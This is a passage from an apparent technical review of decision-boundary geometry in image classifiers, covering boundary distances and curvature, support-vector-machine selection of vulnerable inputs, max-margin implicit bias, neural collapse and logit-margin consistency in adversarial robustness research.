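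Paiton and colleagues used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks classified correctly. The networks were a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet-70, each in an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version. For the two ResNet-50 networks, the next table gives the number of images, out of 100, for which the first or the tenth direction reached the boundary within a given L2 distance. The paper reports these results as accuracies, and dividing by each network's accuracy on clean images gives the counts.

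| L2 distance | Undefended, first direction | Undefended, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

In the undefended network, 89 of the 100 images had at least ten perpendicular directions in which a perturbation of length 0.25 was enough to change the classification. The median length needed in the first direction is slightly above 0.1, close to what the best minimum-norm attacks found on another undefended CIFAR-10 network. An attacker who misses the best direction in the first network therefore still has many others that are nearly as good.

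The boundary can be close along each of several perpendicular directions but far away in the directions between them. To check for this, Paiton and colleagues took the subspace spanned by the first n directions, for n up to 50, drew 100 random directions inside it, and used a binary search to find the boundary along each. The distances grew smoothly but less than proportionally with n, and most of the growth occurred in the first few dimensions. For one image in the undefended network, the average distance over random directions in its 50-dimensional subspace was only 0.093. In some two-dimensional slices, the boundary was much farther away between two of the directions, but these slices were less common.

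However, the averages include only boundary points at which every pixel value was still valid. These made up at least 40% of the sampled directions in the undefended network and at least 60% in the adversarially trained one. Many of the excluded directions probably pointed away from the nearest part of the boundary and may have run a long way through the correct class. The slow growth in distance describes only the directions that reached the boundary at a valid image, so it would be wrong to picture the boundary as a small closed shell around the input.

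The results for MNIST are less striking, although Paiton and colleagues consider them largely consistent with those for CIFAR-10. For more than 95% of the 500 MNIST images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. In the undefended network, the first direction reached the boundary within a distance of 2 for 98% of images, but the fifth did so for only about 15%. In six-dimensional subspaces, about 90% of random directions met the boundary only outside the legal pixel range. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or white, so a perturbation has little room to darken the black ones or lighten the white ones. A boundary distance that grows slowly from one direction to the next may therefore be a property of colour photographs more than of neural networks in general.

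### What adversarial training changes

The table above also shows that adversarial training moves the boundary farther from the inputs. Within an L2 distance of 0.5, the budget used in training, the first direction reached the boundary for every image on the undefended network but for only 28 on the adversarially trained one. The gap is wider for the tenth direction, at 100 images against 4. So the defence also protects against attacks in directions other than the most effective one.

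Boundary distances also varied less within the subspaces of the adversarially trained network. But its perturbations became visible at around the twentieth direction, while those for the undefended network were still hard to see at the fiftieth. One would expect this if only larger changes can fool the adversarially trained network.

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature for 50 of the images, at ten boundary points each. In a ReLU network, the second derivatives of the logits are zero almost everywhere, so the formula above gives no curvature. They therefore trained versions with a smooth unit, the ELU, and the switch hardly changed accuracy with or without an attack. It is reasonable to guess that the boundary of a ReLU network has the same shape at a slightly coarser scale, but they did not test this.

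Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. Near clean images, the undefended network's boundary tended to have negative mean curvature. The boundary curved more within the subspaces of adversarial directions than within random subspaces, and more near adversarial examples than at points between two test images. Adversarial training made it flatter in both places, with the largest difference within the adversarial subspaces.

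Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues had already reviewed evidence linking flatness to robustness, including methods that penalise curvature directly during ordinary training and produce networks about as robust as adversarially trained ones. This is better evidence that curvature causally affects robustness than the before-and-after comparison alone. But much of this earlier work measured the curvature of the loss, and scaling the logits changes that curvature without moving the boundary. Paiton and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the boundary itself, though only for a few networks.

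Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects the boundary much more than the architecture does. The two undefended networks had very similar distances, despite a large difference in size. Of the two adversarially trained networks, the WideResNet-70 had larger distances, but its training settings also differed, and the researchers think these mattered more than the architecture. Both designs belong to the ResNet family, so the comparison provides little evidence about other types of network. For the larger networks, they measured curvature on only ten images. They trained each CIFAR-10 network from a single random starting point, relying on MNIST experiments in which results barely varied across five starting points.

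They also counted which wrong classes appeared among the 50 directions. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training spread the directions more evenly over the wrong classes for eight of the ten categories, all except birds and ships. In the WideResNet-70, it did so for only six, and the effect on cats was reversed. An attacker who doesn't care which wrong class results may have a wider choice against an adversarially trained network, but the evidence for this is weak.

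### Isolated pockets, spikes and flat sheets

Paiton and colleagues regard their results as contradicting two early explanations of adversarial examples as rare exceptions. They attribute the first, that adversarial examples are isolated, to Szegedy and colleagues, and the second, that they arise from sharp protrusions of the boundary, to Yu and colleagues (2019).

For CIFAR-10, the evidence against isolated pockets is strong. An isolated adversarial example would have correctly classified images all around it, yet most images had ten or more nearby directions leading to a wrong class, and moving between these directions usually kept the boundary close. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had earlier found similar evidence on ImageNet in *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017). They paired an adversarially altered photograph with an ordinary one that the network gave the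 same label, and looked for a path between them along which the label never changed. They started with a straight line and, if it left the class, moved its midpoint back into the class and repeated the procedure on each half. They found a path for all 1,000 pairs, which suggests that the adversarial examples belonged to the same large region as genuine members of the class, although they could check only sampled points along each path.

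A weaker version of the pocket hypothesis still holds. Adversarial examples are very hard to find by chance, because 50 dimensions is a small part of 3,072. On average, a random perturbation has about 13% of its length inside a given 50-dimensional subspace, since √(50/3072) ≈ 0.13. To move an image by 0.25 within the subspace, random noise would need a total length of about 2, and it might still push the image away from the boundary. This is why a network can withstand a lot of random noise even though an attacker can choose among dozens of directions.

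The case against spikes is less complete. A boundary that stays close to the image across most of a 10- or 50-dimensional subspace can't consist only of sharp points. But in the undefended networks, the boundary tends to have negative curvature, meaning that it bulges towards the image near its closest point. In the slices where it runs far from the image between two directions, it looks more like protrusions than a smooth wall.

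Fawzi and colleagues had proposed instead that the boundary is flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. They computed the principal curvatures at the nearest boundary point for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using two small networks, LeNet and NiN. Most of the curvatures were close to zero, and the rest tended to be negative. Paiton and colleagues' results agree with this and also show that the curved directions are concentrated where the boundary is closest.

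The two teams disagree about how to calculate curvature, though. Paiton and colleagues tested several published formulas on spheres, where the right answer is known. A sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions should have nine principal curvatures, all equal to 1. Paiton and colleagues report an average error of 0.1 for a formula that Poole and colleagues used in 2016. That formula returns ten values instead of nine, and nine correct values with one spurious zero have an average error of exactly 0.1, so the formula is right for every direction along the sphere.

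Fawzi and colleagues' version differs in one step, a projection meant to remove the part of a vector perpendicular to the boundary. As printed, the projection doesn't scale the gradient to length 1, and Paiton and colleagues report far larger errors for this version. But directions along the boundary are already at right angles to the gradient, so the projection leaves them unchanged with or without the scaling. The omission may affect some of the averages in the earlier work, but it doesn't overturn the finding that most directions are flat.

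### Directions that images share

Fawzi and colleagues also asked whether the boundary curves in the same directions near different images. They found the directions in which it curved most near each of 100 training images and extracted the patterns these directions shared. Near 1,000 other images, the LeNet boundary was much more curved along the shared directions than along random ones. The strongest shared directions each looked like a small striped patch in one part of the image.

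The first 200 shared directions span a subspace with about 6.5% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Random noise has a quarter of its length in this subspace, as expected. Adversarial perturbations had 64% of their length there on LeNet and 60% on NiN, while the difference between two ordinary images had only about 10%. Noise confined to the subspace also caused many more errors than noise of the same size outside it. The networks are therefore most sensitive to changes that contribute little to the differences between real photographs.

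These shared directions help explain universal adversarial perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes a network to misclassify most images it is added to. One pattern can't point straight at the nearest boundary of every image, but it can still cross the boundary for many of them if the boundary wraps around those images in the same directions. In the two-pixel example, the boundary that wrapped around the input was only 16% farther away for an attacker who aimed 45 degrees off. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that universal perturbations lie mostly within the subspace of shared, highly curved directions.

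They also report that the smallest perturbations for different images point in similar directions and together span only a small subspace. An attacker can therefore compute one perturbation and reuse it without computing new gradients for each image. Paiton and colleagues' 50 directions are specific to each image, so their experiment can't confirm or contradict this finding. Shared directions are of limited help in predicting which clean inputs are vulnerable unless images also differ in their distance to the boundary along those directions.

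### The surroundings of an adversarial example

A clean image and its adversarial example lie on opposite sides of the boundary, so the boundary's curvature has opposite signs when measured from each. If the boundary bulges towards the clean image, it wraps around the adversarial example just beyond it.

Fawzi and colleagues used this to build a detector that labels an image as clean or adversarial according to the sign of the average curvature. It correctly labelled 97% of clean images and 96% of adversarial ones on LeNet, and 94% and 93% on NiN. For ImageNet networks, where computing every curvature would take too long, they estimated the average from random directions at the image itself. With a well-chosen threshold, the detector was more than 95% accurate on GoogLeNet. It also correctly guessed the original label of 92% of adversarial examples on GoogLeNet, but only 74% on VGG-19.

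The detector was tested on DeepFool's perturbations, which stop just across the boundary. Its accuracy fell when the perturbations were multiplied by two or five, because the curvature at the image was then less closely related to the part of the boundary the image had crossed. An attacker willing to make a slightly larger change could therefore weaken this defence.

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance from clean and adversarial inputs to the decision boundary in many random directions, and found differences between the two kinds of input. For MNIST, they generated 784 perpendicular directions, enough to span the input space, but then clipped the pixel values to the legal range. Paiton and colleagues object that clipping changes the angle of a perturbation. When they repeated the step on 100 images, no two directions were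 still perpendicular. The measurements therefore covered the surroundings of each input unevenly and probably favoured the corners of the pixel range. This weakens any conclusion about the number of dimensions involved, but clean and adversarial inputs could still differ in the way He and colleagues described.

Both comparisons concern images that an attacker has already changed. A potential adversarial sample is a clean image, so the boundary around it bends the same way as around other clean images, and the sign of the curvature would not distinguish it from them.

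### How much boundary there is

Another way to describe a boundary is by its surface area. Within a given region, a complicated, folded boundary has a larger surface area than a smooth one. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, estimate this area by measuring the volume of a thin band around the boundary. If the band extends a distance ε on each side, its volume is approximately 2ε times the surface area. For example, if an input has two pixels and the boundary is a circle of radius 2, the circumference is 12.57 and a band with ε = 0.1 has an area of 2.51.

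To measure the band, they drew 100,000 random points in a chosen region and ran FGSM from each one with a very small budget. The share of points whose label FGSM changed estimates the share of the region that the band fills. The sampling error doesn't grow with the number of pixels, which makes the method practical for images. But FGSM sometimes misses a boundary that is within the budget, so the estimate is a lower bound. The estimate was especially unreliable far from the training data, where gradients were often close to zero.

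Burfitt and colleagues sampled around the training images and around boundary points, which they found with a binary search along the line joining two images of different classes. In *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019) looked for boundary points that resemble real images more closely. They trained one network to push images across the boundary and another to push them back, then searched between the two results.

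Burfitt and colleagues trained small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes). They varied the rate of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and trained ten networks at each setting. In convolutional networks, which are designed for images, the volume around the training images reached a minimum at or just before the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. They describe volume and accuracy as inversely proportional, which is a stronger claim than the results support. The volume between classes generally rose with dropout, even while accuracy was improving. In fully connected networks, which have no special structure for images, the pattern varied by dataset.

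Their argument for using FGSM also contains a mistake. FGSM measures distance in the L-infinity norm, but the band formula uses L2 distances, so they calculate the average ratio of L2 to L-infinity distance for a randomly oriented flat boundary. They get about 0.8 for large images, but the ratio can't be below 1, because the L2 length of a perturbation is never smaller than its largest entry. The linear margin formula gives about √(2n/π) for n pixel values, or about 44 for a CIFAR-10 image. The comparison between networks requires only a roughly constant ratio, so it may still hold with the corrected value, though real boundaries aren't randomly oriented.

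The volume around the training images is an average over small cubes, one centred on each image, so the same procedure could score each image separately. Burfitt and colleagues didn't test whether such scores identify vulnerable images or include any adversarially trained networks. Most of their cubes allowed each pixel value to move by 0.2, or 51 brightness steps, far more than the usual limit of 8.

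### What a flat boundary gives an attacker

If the boundary near an image were flat and the scores changed at a constant rate on the way to it, one gradient would be enough to find the nearest boundary point. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues explain the success of simple gradient attacks this way. They report that in most networks the gradient at the image points almost in the direction of the smallest perturbation. The same flatness helps with norms such as L1, where the search is otherwise harder, because repeated flat approximations like DeepFool's also work there.

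A boundary with low mean curvature can still curve strongly in a few directions. If 20 of the 3,071 principal curvatures were 1 and the rest were zero, the mean would be only 0.0065, but an attacker moving in those 20 directions would meet a strongly curved boundary. The curved directions are largely the ones that attacks use, so the boundary is less flat for an attacker than for random noise. The score can also change at an uneven rate along the attack path, as it did in the one-input example.

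DeepFool's results are consistent with adversarial training flattening the boundary. Its median perturbation was 3.4 times as large as SuperDeepFool's on an undefended ImageNet network, but only 1.7 times as large on an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training therefore probably makes a straight-line estimate of the distance to the boundary more accurate, as well as moving the boundary away from the image.

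## Selecting candidate inputs with a support vector machine

Nazemi and Fieguth trained a support vector machine on the network's features for correctly classified test images. They selected the images that determined where the support vector machine's boundary lay as their potential adversarial samples. They worked with features rather than in pixel space, where estimating an image's distance to the network's decision boundary requires guessing how that boundary bends along the way.

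### The soft-margin support vector machine

A support vector machine, in its basic form, separates two classes with a flat boundary. Let z_n be the features of image n and y_n its label, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The machine computes a score f(z) = w · z + b, whose sign gives the class. Training finds the w and b that minimise

½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y_n f(z_n))

where the sum runs over all the images used for training. The product y_n f(z_n) is positive when image n is on the correct side of the boundary, and it grows as the image moves farther away.

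The surfaces f = 1 and f = −1 run parallel to the boundary, at a distance of 1/‖w‖ on either side. The band between them is the machine's margin, which is a property of the whole classifier, unlike the input margin of a single image. Minimising the term ½‖w‖² widens the band. The sum penalises every image that lies inside the band or on the wrong side of the boundary, and C sets the weight of this penalty. A soft-margin machine permits such images subject to the penalty, while a hard-margin machine permits none.

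At the minimum, the two terms balance, which gives

w = Σ α_n y_n z_n, with every α_n between 0 and C

The number α_n is the dual weight of image n. If y_n f(z_n) is above 1, the penalty is zero and stays at zero when the boundary moves slightly, so α_n = 0. If y_n f(z_n) is below 1, the penalty changes at the full rate C, so α_n = C. If y_n f(z_n) equals 1, the image is on the edge of the band, at the corner between the flat and sloping parts of the penalty, and α_n can take any value from 0 to C. The support vectors are the images with non-zero weights, so each lies on the edge of the band, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary. Retraining on only the support vectors would give the same boundary.

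Lowering C reduces the penalty for violations, so the band widens and includes more images. Suppose each image has a single feature, with one class at 1, 2 and 3 and the other at −1, −2 and −3. The boundary is at 0 by symmetry, whatever the value of C.

| C | w | Edges of the band | Support vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 and 1 | −1, 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −2 and 2 | −2, −1, 1, 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | −3 and 3 | all six |

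The images nearest the boundary are support vectors at every setting of C, but at C = 0.05 the farthest images are too. Support vectors are therefore reliably close to the boundary only when the band is narrow. The effect of C also depends on the scale of the features and the number of images, so a value that suits one network may be far too large or too small for another.

### From test images to support vectors

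Nazemi and Fieguth ran the test set through a trained network, discarded the images it misclassified, and saved the outputs of the last convolutional layer for the rest. They then trained ten one-versus-rest support vector machines on these features, each separating one of the ten classes from the other nine, and selected the images that were support vectors. They don't explain how they combined the ten sets of support vectors, but presumably they included an image if any machine gave it a non-zero weight.

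They tested the selection on two undefended networks, LeNet on MNIST and the much deeper VGG19 on CIFAR-10. They attacked every correctly classified image, selected or not, with iterative FGSM and DeepFool, using seven L-infinity limits for each attack, starting at 0.0001. DeepFool has no built-in limit, so they seem to have counted a success only when the change stayed within the L-infinity limit.

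Two numbers summarise each result. Coverage is the share of successfully attacked images that the method selected. Lift is coverage divided by the share of all images that the method selected. Picking images at random gives a lift of about 1, because a random 20% of the images would contain about 20% of the successes.

### Results on MNIST

LeNet classified 9,823 of the 10,000 test digits correctly. The next table shows the coverage for each value of C. The brackets in the column headings show the number of successful attacks.

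| C | Digits selected | Iterative FGSM, 0.05 (500) | Iterative FGSM, 0.1 (1,903) | DeepFool, 0.1 (512) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,239 (13%) | 86% | 52% | 88% |
| 2 | 1,436 (15%) | 91% | 58% | 93% |
| 1 | 1,763 (18%) | 94% | 67% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 2,274 (23%) | 99% | 78% | 99% |

Nazemi and Fieguth write that the selections cover at least 60% of iterative FGSM's successes while containing less than 25% of the images. But in their own figures, the two smaller selections cover only 52% and 58% at the largest budget. The selections are still clearly better than random. At C = 5, iterative FGSM with a budget of 0.1 succeeded on 79% of the selected digits and only 11% of the others, a lift of 4.1.

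### Results on CIFAR-10

VGG19 classified 9,228 of the 10,000 test images correctly. As C fell from 500 to 0.035, the number of images selected rose from 195 to 5,633. Nazemi and Fieguth's abstract reports the largest selection, which contains 61% of the correctly classified images. It includes 4,603 of the 5,636 images on which iterative FGSM succeeded (81.7%) and 3,376 of the 3,667 on which DeepFool succeeded (92%).

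These figures come from the largest budget, which the published table lists as 0.01. This must be a misprint, because the table already has a row for 0.01 with far fewer successes. The intended value is presumably 0.1, as in the MNIST experiment.

The selection covers 82% of the images that iterative FGSM could attack successfully, while a random selection of the same size would cover 61%. This is a lift of 1.34, and the lift for DeepFool is 1.51. Iterative FGSM succeeded on 82% of the selected images and 29% of the rest. For DeepFool, the rates were 60% and 8%. An attacker who skipped the unselected images would do 39% less work but miss more than a thousand images that iterative FGSM could attack successfully.

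### How high the lift can go

A low lift doesn't necessarily mean a poor selection. Suppose there are N images, of which the method selects S and an attack succeeds on V, with B images in both groups. Then

lift = (B/V) / (S/N) = (B/S) / (V/N)

B can't exceed V, so the lift can't exceed N/S, which is 1 divided by the share of images selected. B also can't exceed S, so the lift can't exceed N/V, which is 1 divided by the share of images on which the attack succeeds. If the attack succeeds on half of all images, no selection method can have a lift above 2. If it succeeds on every image, the lift is always 1.

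In the abstract's result, S and V are almost equal, at 5,633 and 5,636, so both limits are 1.64. A perfect selection would therefore have achieved 1.64, compared with the actual 1.34. The table below shows how iterative FGSM's results on CIFAR-10 change with the budget. The last three columns give the coverage, with the lift in brackets.

| Budget | Successes | Limit on lift, N/V | 195 selected | 1,273 selected | 5,633 selected |
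|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 129 | 71.5 | 75% (35.6) | 100% (7.2) | 100% (1.6) |
| 0.005 | 818 | 11.3 | 22% (10.6) | 91% (6.6) | 100% (1.6) |
| 0.01 | 1,801 | 5.1 | 11% (5.0) | 63% (4.5) | 99.9% (1.6) |
| 0.05 | 4,819 | 1.9 | 4% (1.9) | 26% (1.9) | 89% (1.5) |
| 0.1 (presumed) | 5,636 | 1.6 | 3% (1.6) | 22% (1.6) | 82% (1.3) |

The method looks much better at small budgets. At a budget of 0.001, the machine selected 195 images, 2% of the total, and these included 97 of the 129 on which the attack succeeded. The attack succeeded on half of the selected images and on about one in 280 of the others. At 0.01 and above, nearly all of these 195 images were vulnerable, so the lift was close to its limit, and coverage was low only because the machine had selected so few images.

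If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, which is too small a change for an ordinary image file to store. The method therefore works best at the budget where attacks are least practical. The usual budget of 8/255, about 0.031, falls between the rows for 0.01 and 0.05, so the limit on lift is between 1.9 and 5.1.

One number in the original table also looks odd. Lowering C from 1 to 0.5 adds 426 images to the selection but raises the number of successes at a budget of 0.005 by only one, from 747 to 748. The next setting, C = 0.1, includes all 70 successes that were still missing. A misprint seems more likely, though the number could be correct, because a selection with a smaller C need not contain every image from the previous one.

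### How many images were really vulnerable

The lift depends on V, the number of images on which the attack can succeed, so a weak attack distorts it. VGG19 had no defence, and the largest budget, 0.1, let each pixel value move by about 25 brightness steps, three times the usual limit. Iterative FGSM still failed on 39% of the images.

Other undefended CIFAR-10 networks have been far easier to attack. SuperDeepFool's median L2 perturbation on one of them was about 0.09, so at least half of the images were vulnerable within an L-infinity budget of 0.1. An attack designed for the L-infinity norm would probably have succeeded on more images.

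A stronger attack would therefore probably have succeeded on nearly every image at this budget, and the lift would have fallen to nearly 1. Nazemi and Fieguth don't report how many steps their iterative attack took or whether they checked for gradient masking, which can make an attack fail mainly on images with very high class scores. If that happened here, those images would also tend to be outside the selection, so the 29% success rate among unselected images would be too low and the lift too high.

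At a budget of 0.05, DeepFool succeeded on 1,615 CIFAR-10 images and iterative FGSM succeeded on 4,819, so DeepFool missed at least 3,204 vulnerable images. DeepFool's higher coverage at the largest budget, 92% against 82%, may only mean that it succeeded on the easiest images, which were also the most likely to be selected.

The support vector machine uses no information about the attack, so its selection can't depend on the attack, although Nazemi and Fieguth conclude from the similar results that it depends weakly on it. The coverage can depend on the attack, but they compared only two attacks, both of which follow the network's gradients.

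### The missing baseline

Extracting the features requires running each image through the network, and finishing that run also gives the image's class scores. The simplest way to select images would be to keep those with the lowest logit margins, or those where the network gives its answer the lowest probability. Nazemi and Fieguth tried neither, though they could have taken the 195 images with the smallest logit margins and counted how many of the 129 successes at a budget of 0.001 were among them. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the support vector machine contributed anything beyond the network's own scores.

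They also say the method is fast and needs little computation, but they report no timings. Training ten linear support vector machines on about 9,000 images is probably quick. But DeepFool also needs little computation, so skipping images might save little time.

The method uses the correct labels to discard misclassified images and to train the support vector machines. This could be easy to avoid by training on the predicted classes instead. These match the labels for every remaining image, so the only change would be that the misclassified images, 772 of them on CIFAR-10, would be kept. No experiment tested this version.

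Fitting the support vector machines to the same images they select from is more limiting. The procedure sorts a fixed batch of images and doesn't score new ones. Adding images to the batch can change which of the existing ones are support vectors. Fitting the machines on one half of the test set and selecting images from the other half that fall inside the band would show whether the method generalises. The published results also cover only one network per dataset, and neither network was adversarially trained.

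### Gradient descent and the widest margin

Selecting images near a support vector machine's boundary helps only if that boundary resembles the network's. Nazemi and Fieguth assume it does as long as the machine isn't overfitted. The machine's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 images was between 99% and 99.98%, so it agreed with VGG19 on nearly all of them. But two classifiers can label almost every image the same way even if their boundaries run through different parts of the space between the classes.

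*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives some theoretical support for the assumption. It proves that when a linear classifier is trained by gradient descent on classes that a flat boundary can separate, the weights grow without limit, while their direction approaches that of a hard-margin support vector machine. This happens even though the training objective does not explicitly require a wide margin. The result therefore supports Nazemi and Fieguth's method, but it weakens their explanation that networks are vulnerable partly because their loss functions ignore the margin.

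The proof relies on the loss falling roughly exponentially as an image's score rises, which the cross-entropy does once the image is on the correct side of the boundary. If two images have scores of 1 and 2 when the weights have length 1, the image with the lower score contributes e, or about 2.7, times as much to the gradient. When the weights have grown to length 10 in the same direction, the scores are 10 and 20, and the ratio is e^10, or about 22,000. The images nearest the boundary, which are the support vectors, therefore come to determine its direction almost entirely.

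But convergence is extremely slow. After t steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, while the distance from the support vector machine's direction is proportional to 1/log t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million.

The theorem applies directly to the last layer of a deep network if the layer's input features stop changing during training and the classes are linearly separable in those features. In *On the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Ding and Gao (2018) claim a version for networks whose features are still being trained, as long as the loss goes to zero. They argue that the features then vary only within bounds, which is a weaker condition than the fixed features the original proof requires.

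Their experiments are closer to what Nazemi and Fieguth needed to know. They trained a network, fitted a linear support vector machine to its training-set features, and plotted both boundaries. The two boundaries had very similar directions for two MNIST classes and for two CIFAR-10 classes. With all ten classes of Fashion MNIST, they agreed in one part of the feature space but diverged around a class whose features were mixed with those of three others. The researchers judged the match by eye and limited the features to two dimensions for plotting, so the results may not hold for an ordinary network, which has hundreds of features.

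*SupportNet* (2018) had already applied the same idea to a different problem, a network's tendency to forget old classes while learning new ones. It fits a support vector machine to the last layer's features and keeps the support vectors from the old data for further training.

Nazemi and Fieguth's procedure departs from the theory in several ways. They trained ten one-versus-rest machines, which is a different problem from the one in Soudry and colleagues' theorem for several classes, where the correct class's score must exceed every other score by at least 1. The theorem also concerns the training images, whereas Nazemi and Fieguth used test images. Standard LeNet has further layers with nonlinear units between the last convolutional layer and the output, so the network's boundary can curve in the space where they fitted a flat one.

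### Results on other optimisers and nonlinear networks

Researchers have since continued to look for the effect in deep networks. *Position* (2026) proposes tracking the margin in the last layer's features after the training error reaches zero, and predicts that the margin will keep growing as the classifier turns toward the maximum-margin solution. It cites experiments by Lyu and Li on MNIST and CIFAR that showed this kind of growth.

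The choice of optimiser can change where training ends up, however. Soudry and colleagues already noticed that Adam, a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, didn't approach the usual support vector machine's direction in a small example. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, studied Adam in deep linear networks, which stack several layers without any nonlinear units. If the learning rate varies as t^α and the network has L layers, their main negative result applies when

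α > 1/L − 1/2

A constant learning rate has α = 0, so the result covers every such network with more than two layers. Gronich and Vardi proved that no single norm describes the margin Adam maximises in this case. Each run still tends toward a wide margin in a weighted L2 norm, but the weighting depends on the training path, so two runs on the same data can settle on different solutions. If the learning rate decays fast enough, Adam predictably favours a wide margin in the L-infinity norm of the parameters instead. Nazemi and Fieguth don't report which optimiser they used.

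Even with ordinary gradient descent, a nonlinear network may take too long to reach the maximum-margin boundary. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network with two ReLU units and two training points, at −1 and 1. The best boundary is at 0, which gives each point an input margin of 1. Gradient descent approaches it, but for almost every starting point the error after t steps is proportional to 1/ln t. If the boundary's position is 1/ln t, it is about 0.14 away from 0 after a thousand steps and 0.07 away after a million.

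Their example also avoids a more general difficulty. The theorems for nonlinear networks describe a margin relative to the size of the network's parameters, and a solution that satisfies their conditions may not maximise the distance in input space. Smorodinsky and colleagues cite other researchers' examples in which idealised gradient descent leads to solutions provably less robust than they could be.

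### Neural collapse

Other research suggests that the network and the support vector machine could end up with the same boundary for a simpler reason. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets and continued after the training error was almost zero. The features of the training images drew together around their class average. The class averages moved toward a symmetrical arrangement in which they were all the same distance from their common centre and the angle between any two was the same, about 96 degrees for ten classes.

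The last layer's weights also aligned with these averages, so the network came to assign inputs to whichever class had the nearest average. Papyan and colleagues call the whole process neural collapse. They proved that once the features have fully collapsed into the symmetrical arrangement, the maximum-margin classifier for those features also has the remaining properties. The network and the multi-class support vector machine would then have the same decision boundaries.

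Complete collapse would also make support vectors useless for choosing among the training images, because all the images of a class would have identical features and be equally far from the boundary. The method can work because test images behave differently. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that features often collapse on the training set but not on the test set. They also mention that in some of their settings, the training features of VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the combination Nazemi and Fieguth used, kept more than a negligible spread.

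Test images can still fall on either side of boundaries that have become nearly symmetrical. In Papyan and colleagues' experiments, the network's answers on test images increasingly agreed with the nearest training average. This makes the missing baseline more important. For a linear classifier, the distance in feature space to the boundary between two classes is exactly the gap between their scores divided by ‖w_i − w_j‖. In a fully collapsed network, that divisor is the same for every pair of classes, so sorting test images by logit margin would sort them exactly by distance to the network's own boundary in feature space. A separately trained support vector machine could at best reproduce that order, with extra work.

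Whether a network collapses depends on its training. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) carried out about 3,900 training runs for *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, mostly with ResNet9 and VGG9, on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. They varied the optimiser and the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the parameters during training. Collapse appeared with plain stochastic gradient descent and with Adam, but not with AdamW, which shrinks the parameters directly instead of adding the shrinkage to the gradient. In one comparison on Fashion MNIST, the mismatch between the last layer's weights and the class averages ended at 0.29 for Adam and 0.78 for AdamW, where zero is a perfect match. No optimiser produced collapse in a realistic training time without weight decay.

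The theory has also become more realistic. Many earlier proofs treated the features as free variables that training could place anywhere. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that features within each class draw together in a three-layer network trained on actual inputs, though it assumes a squared-error loss and an idealised form of gradient descent.

### From features back to pixels

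A distance in feature space helps an attacker only if it predicts the distance in pixel space. Papyan and colleagues suggest that collapse makes networks more robust. They attacked 100 test images per network with DeepFool at different stages of training, and the perturbations it needed grew after the training error reached zero. But longer training may separately increase both collapse and robustness, and DeepFool often overestimates the distance to the boundary.

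*CÆNL* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Su and colleagues, who found that small adversarial perturbations can break up the collapsed arrangement in undefended networks, while in robust networks the features of clean and perturbed images stay aligned. In an undefended network, a clean image can therefore be close to its class average and far from any boundary in feature space, yet a tiny change to its pixels can move it into another class.

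The layers before the last one determine how far a pixel change moves the features, and they may amplify the same change much more for one image than for another. Two images equally far from the flat boundary in feature space can therefore have very different input margins. Nazemi and Fieguth's results at small budgets suggest that feature-space distance and input margin were at least related in VGG19, since the images selected by their features were far easier to attack than the rest.

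## Predicting vulnerability from the logit margin

Nazemi and Fieguth's experiments omit a simple baseline, the logit margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores. Computing it takes one subtraction once the network has classified the image. Ngnawé and colleagues derived the exact condition under which the logit margin can replace the input margin for detecting vulnerable images. They measured how closely 32 adversarially trained networks meet that condition on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

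### From score gap to feature-space distance

The last layer is linear, so the exact formula for a linear classifier's margin applies in feature space. The distance from the image's features to the boundary between the predicted class i and another class j is

(f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_i − w_j‖_q

The image's distance to the decision boundary in feature space is the smallest of these values over all the other classes.

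The logit margin equals the feature-space distance to the boundary multiplied by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors. If the weight vectors of every two classes are the same distance apart, both measures rank images in the same order. If those distances vary, the rankings can differ. Suppose the weight vectors for cats and dogs are 1 apart and those for cats and ships are 2 apart. In one cat photo, the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 3, and in another it exceeds the ship logit by 4, with all other classes far behind. The second photo has the larger logit margin, but it is only 2 units from the boundary, while the first is 3 units away.

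### Margin consistency

Even the exact feature-space distance is only a stand-in for the distance in pixels. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if the logit margin and the input margin put all inputs in the same order. Writing d_in for the input margin and d_out for the logit margin, this means that for any two inputs

d_in(x₁) ≤ d_in(x₂) exactly when d_out(x₁) ≤ d_out(x₂)

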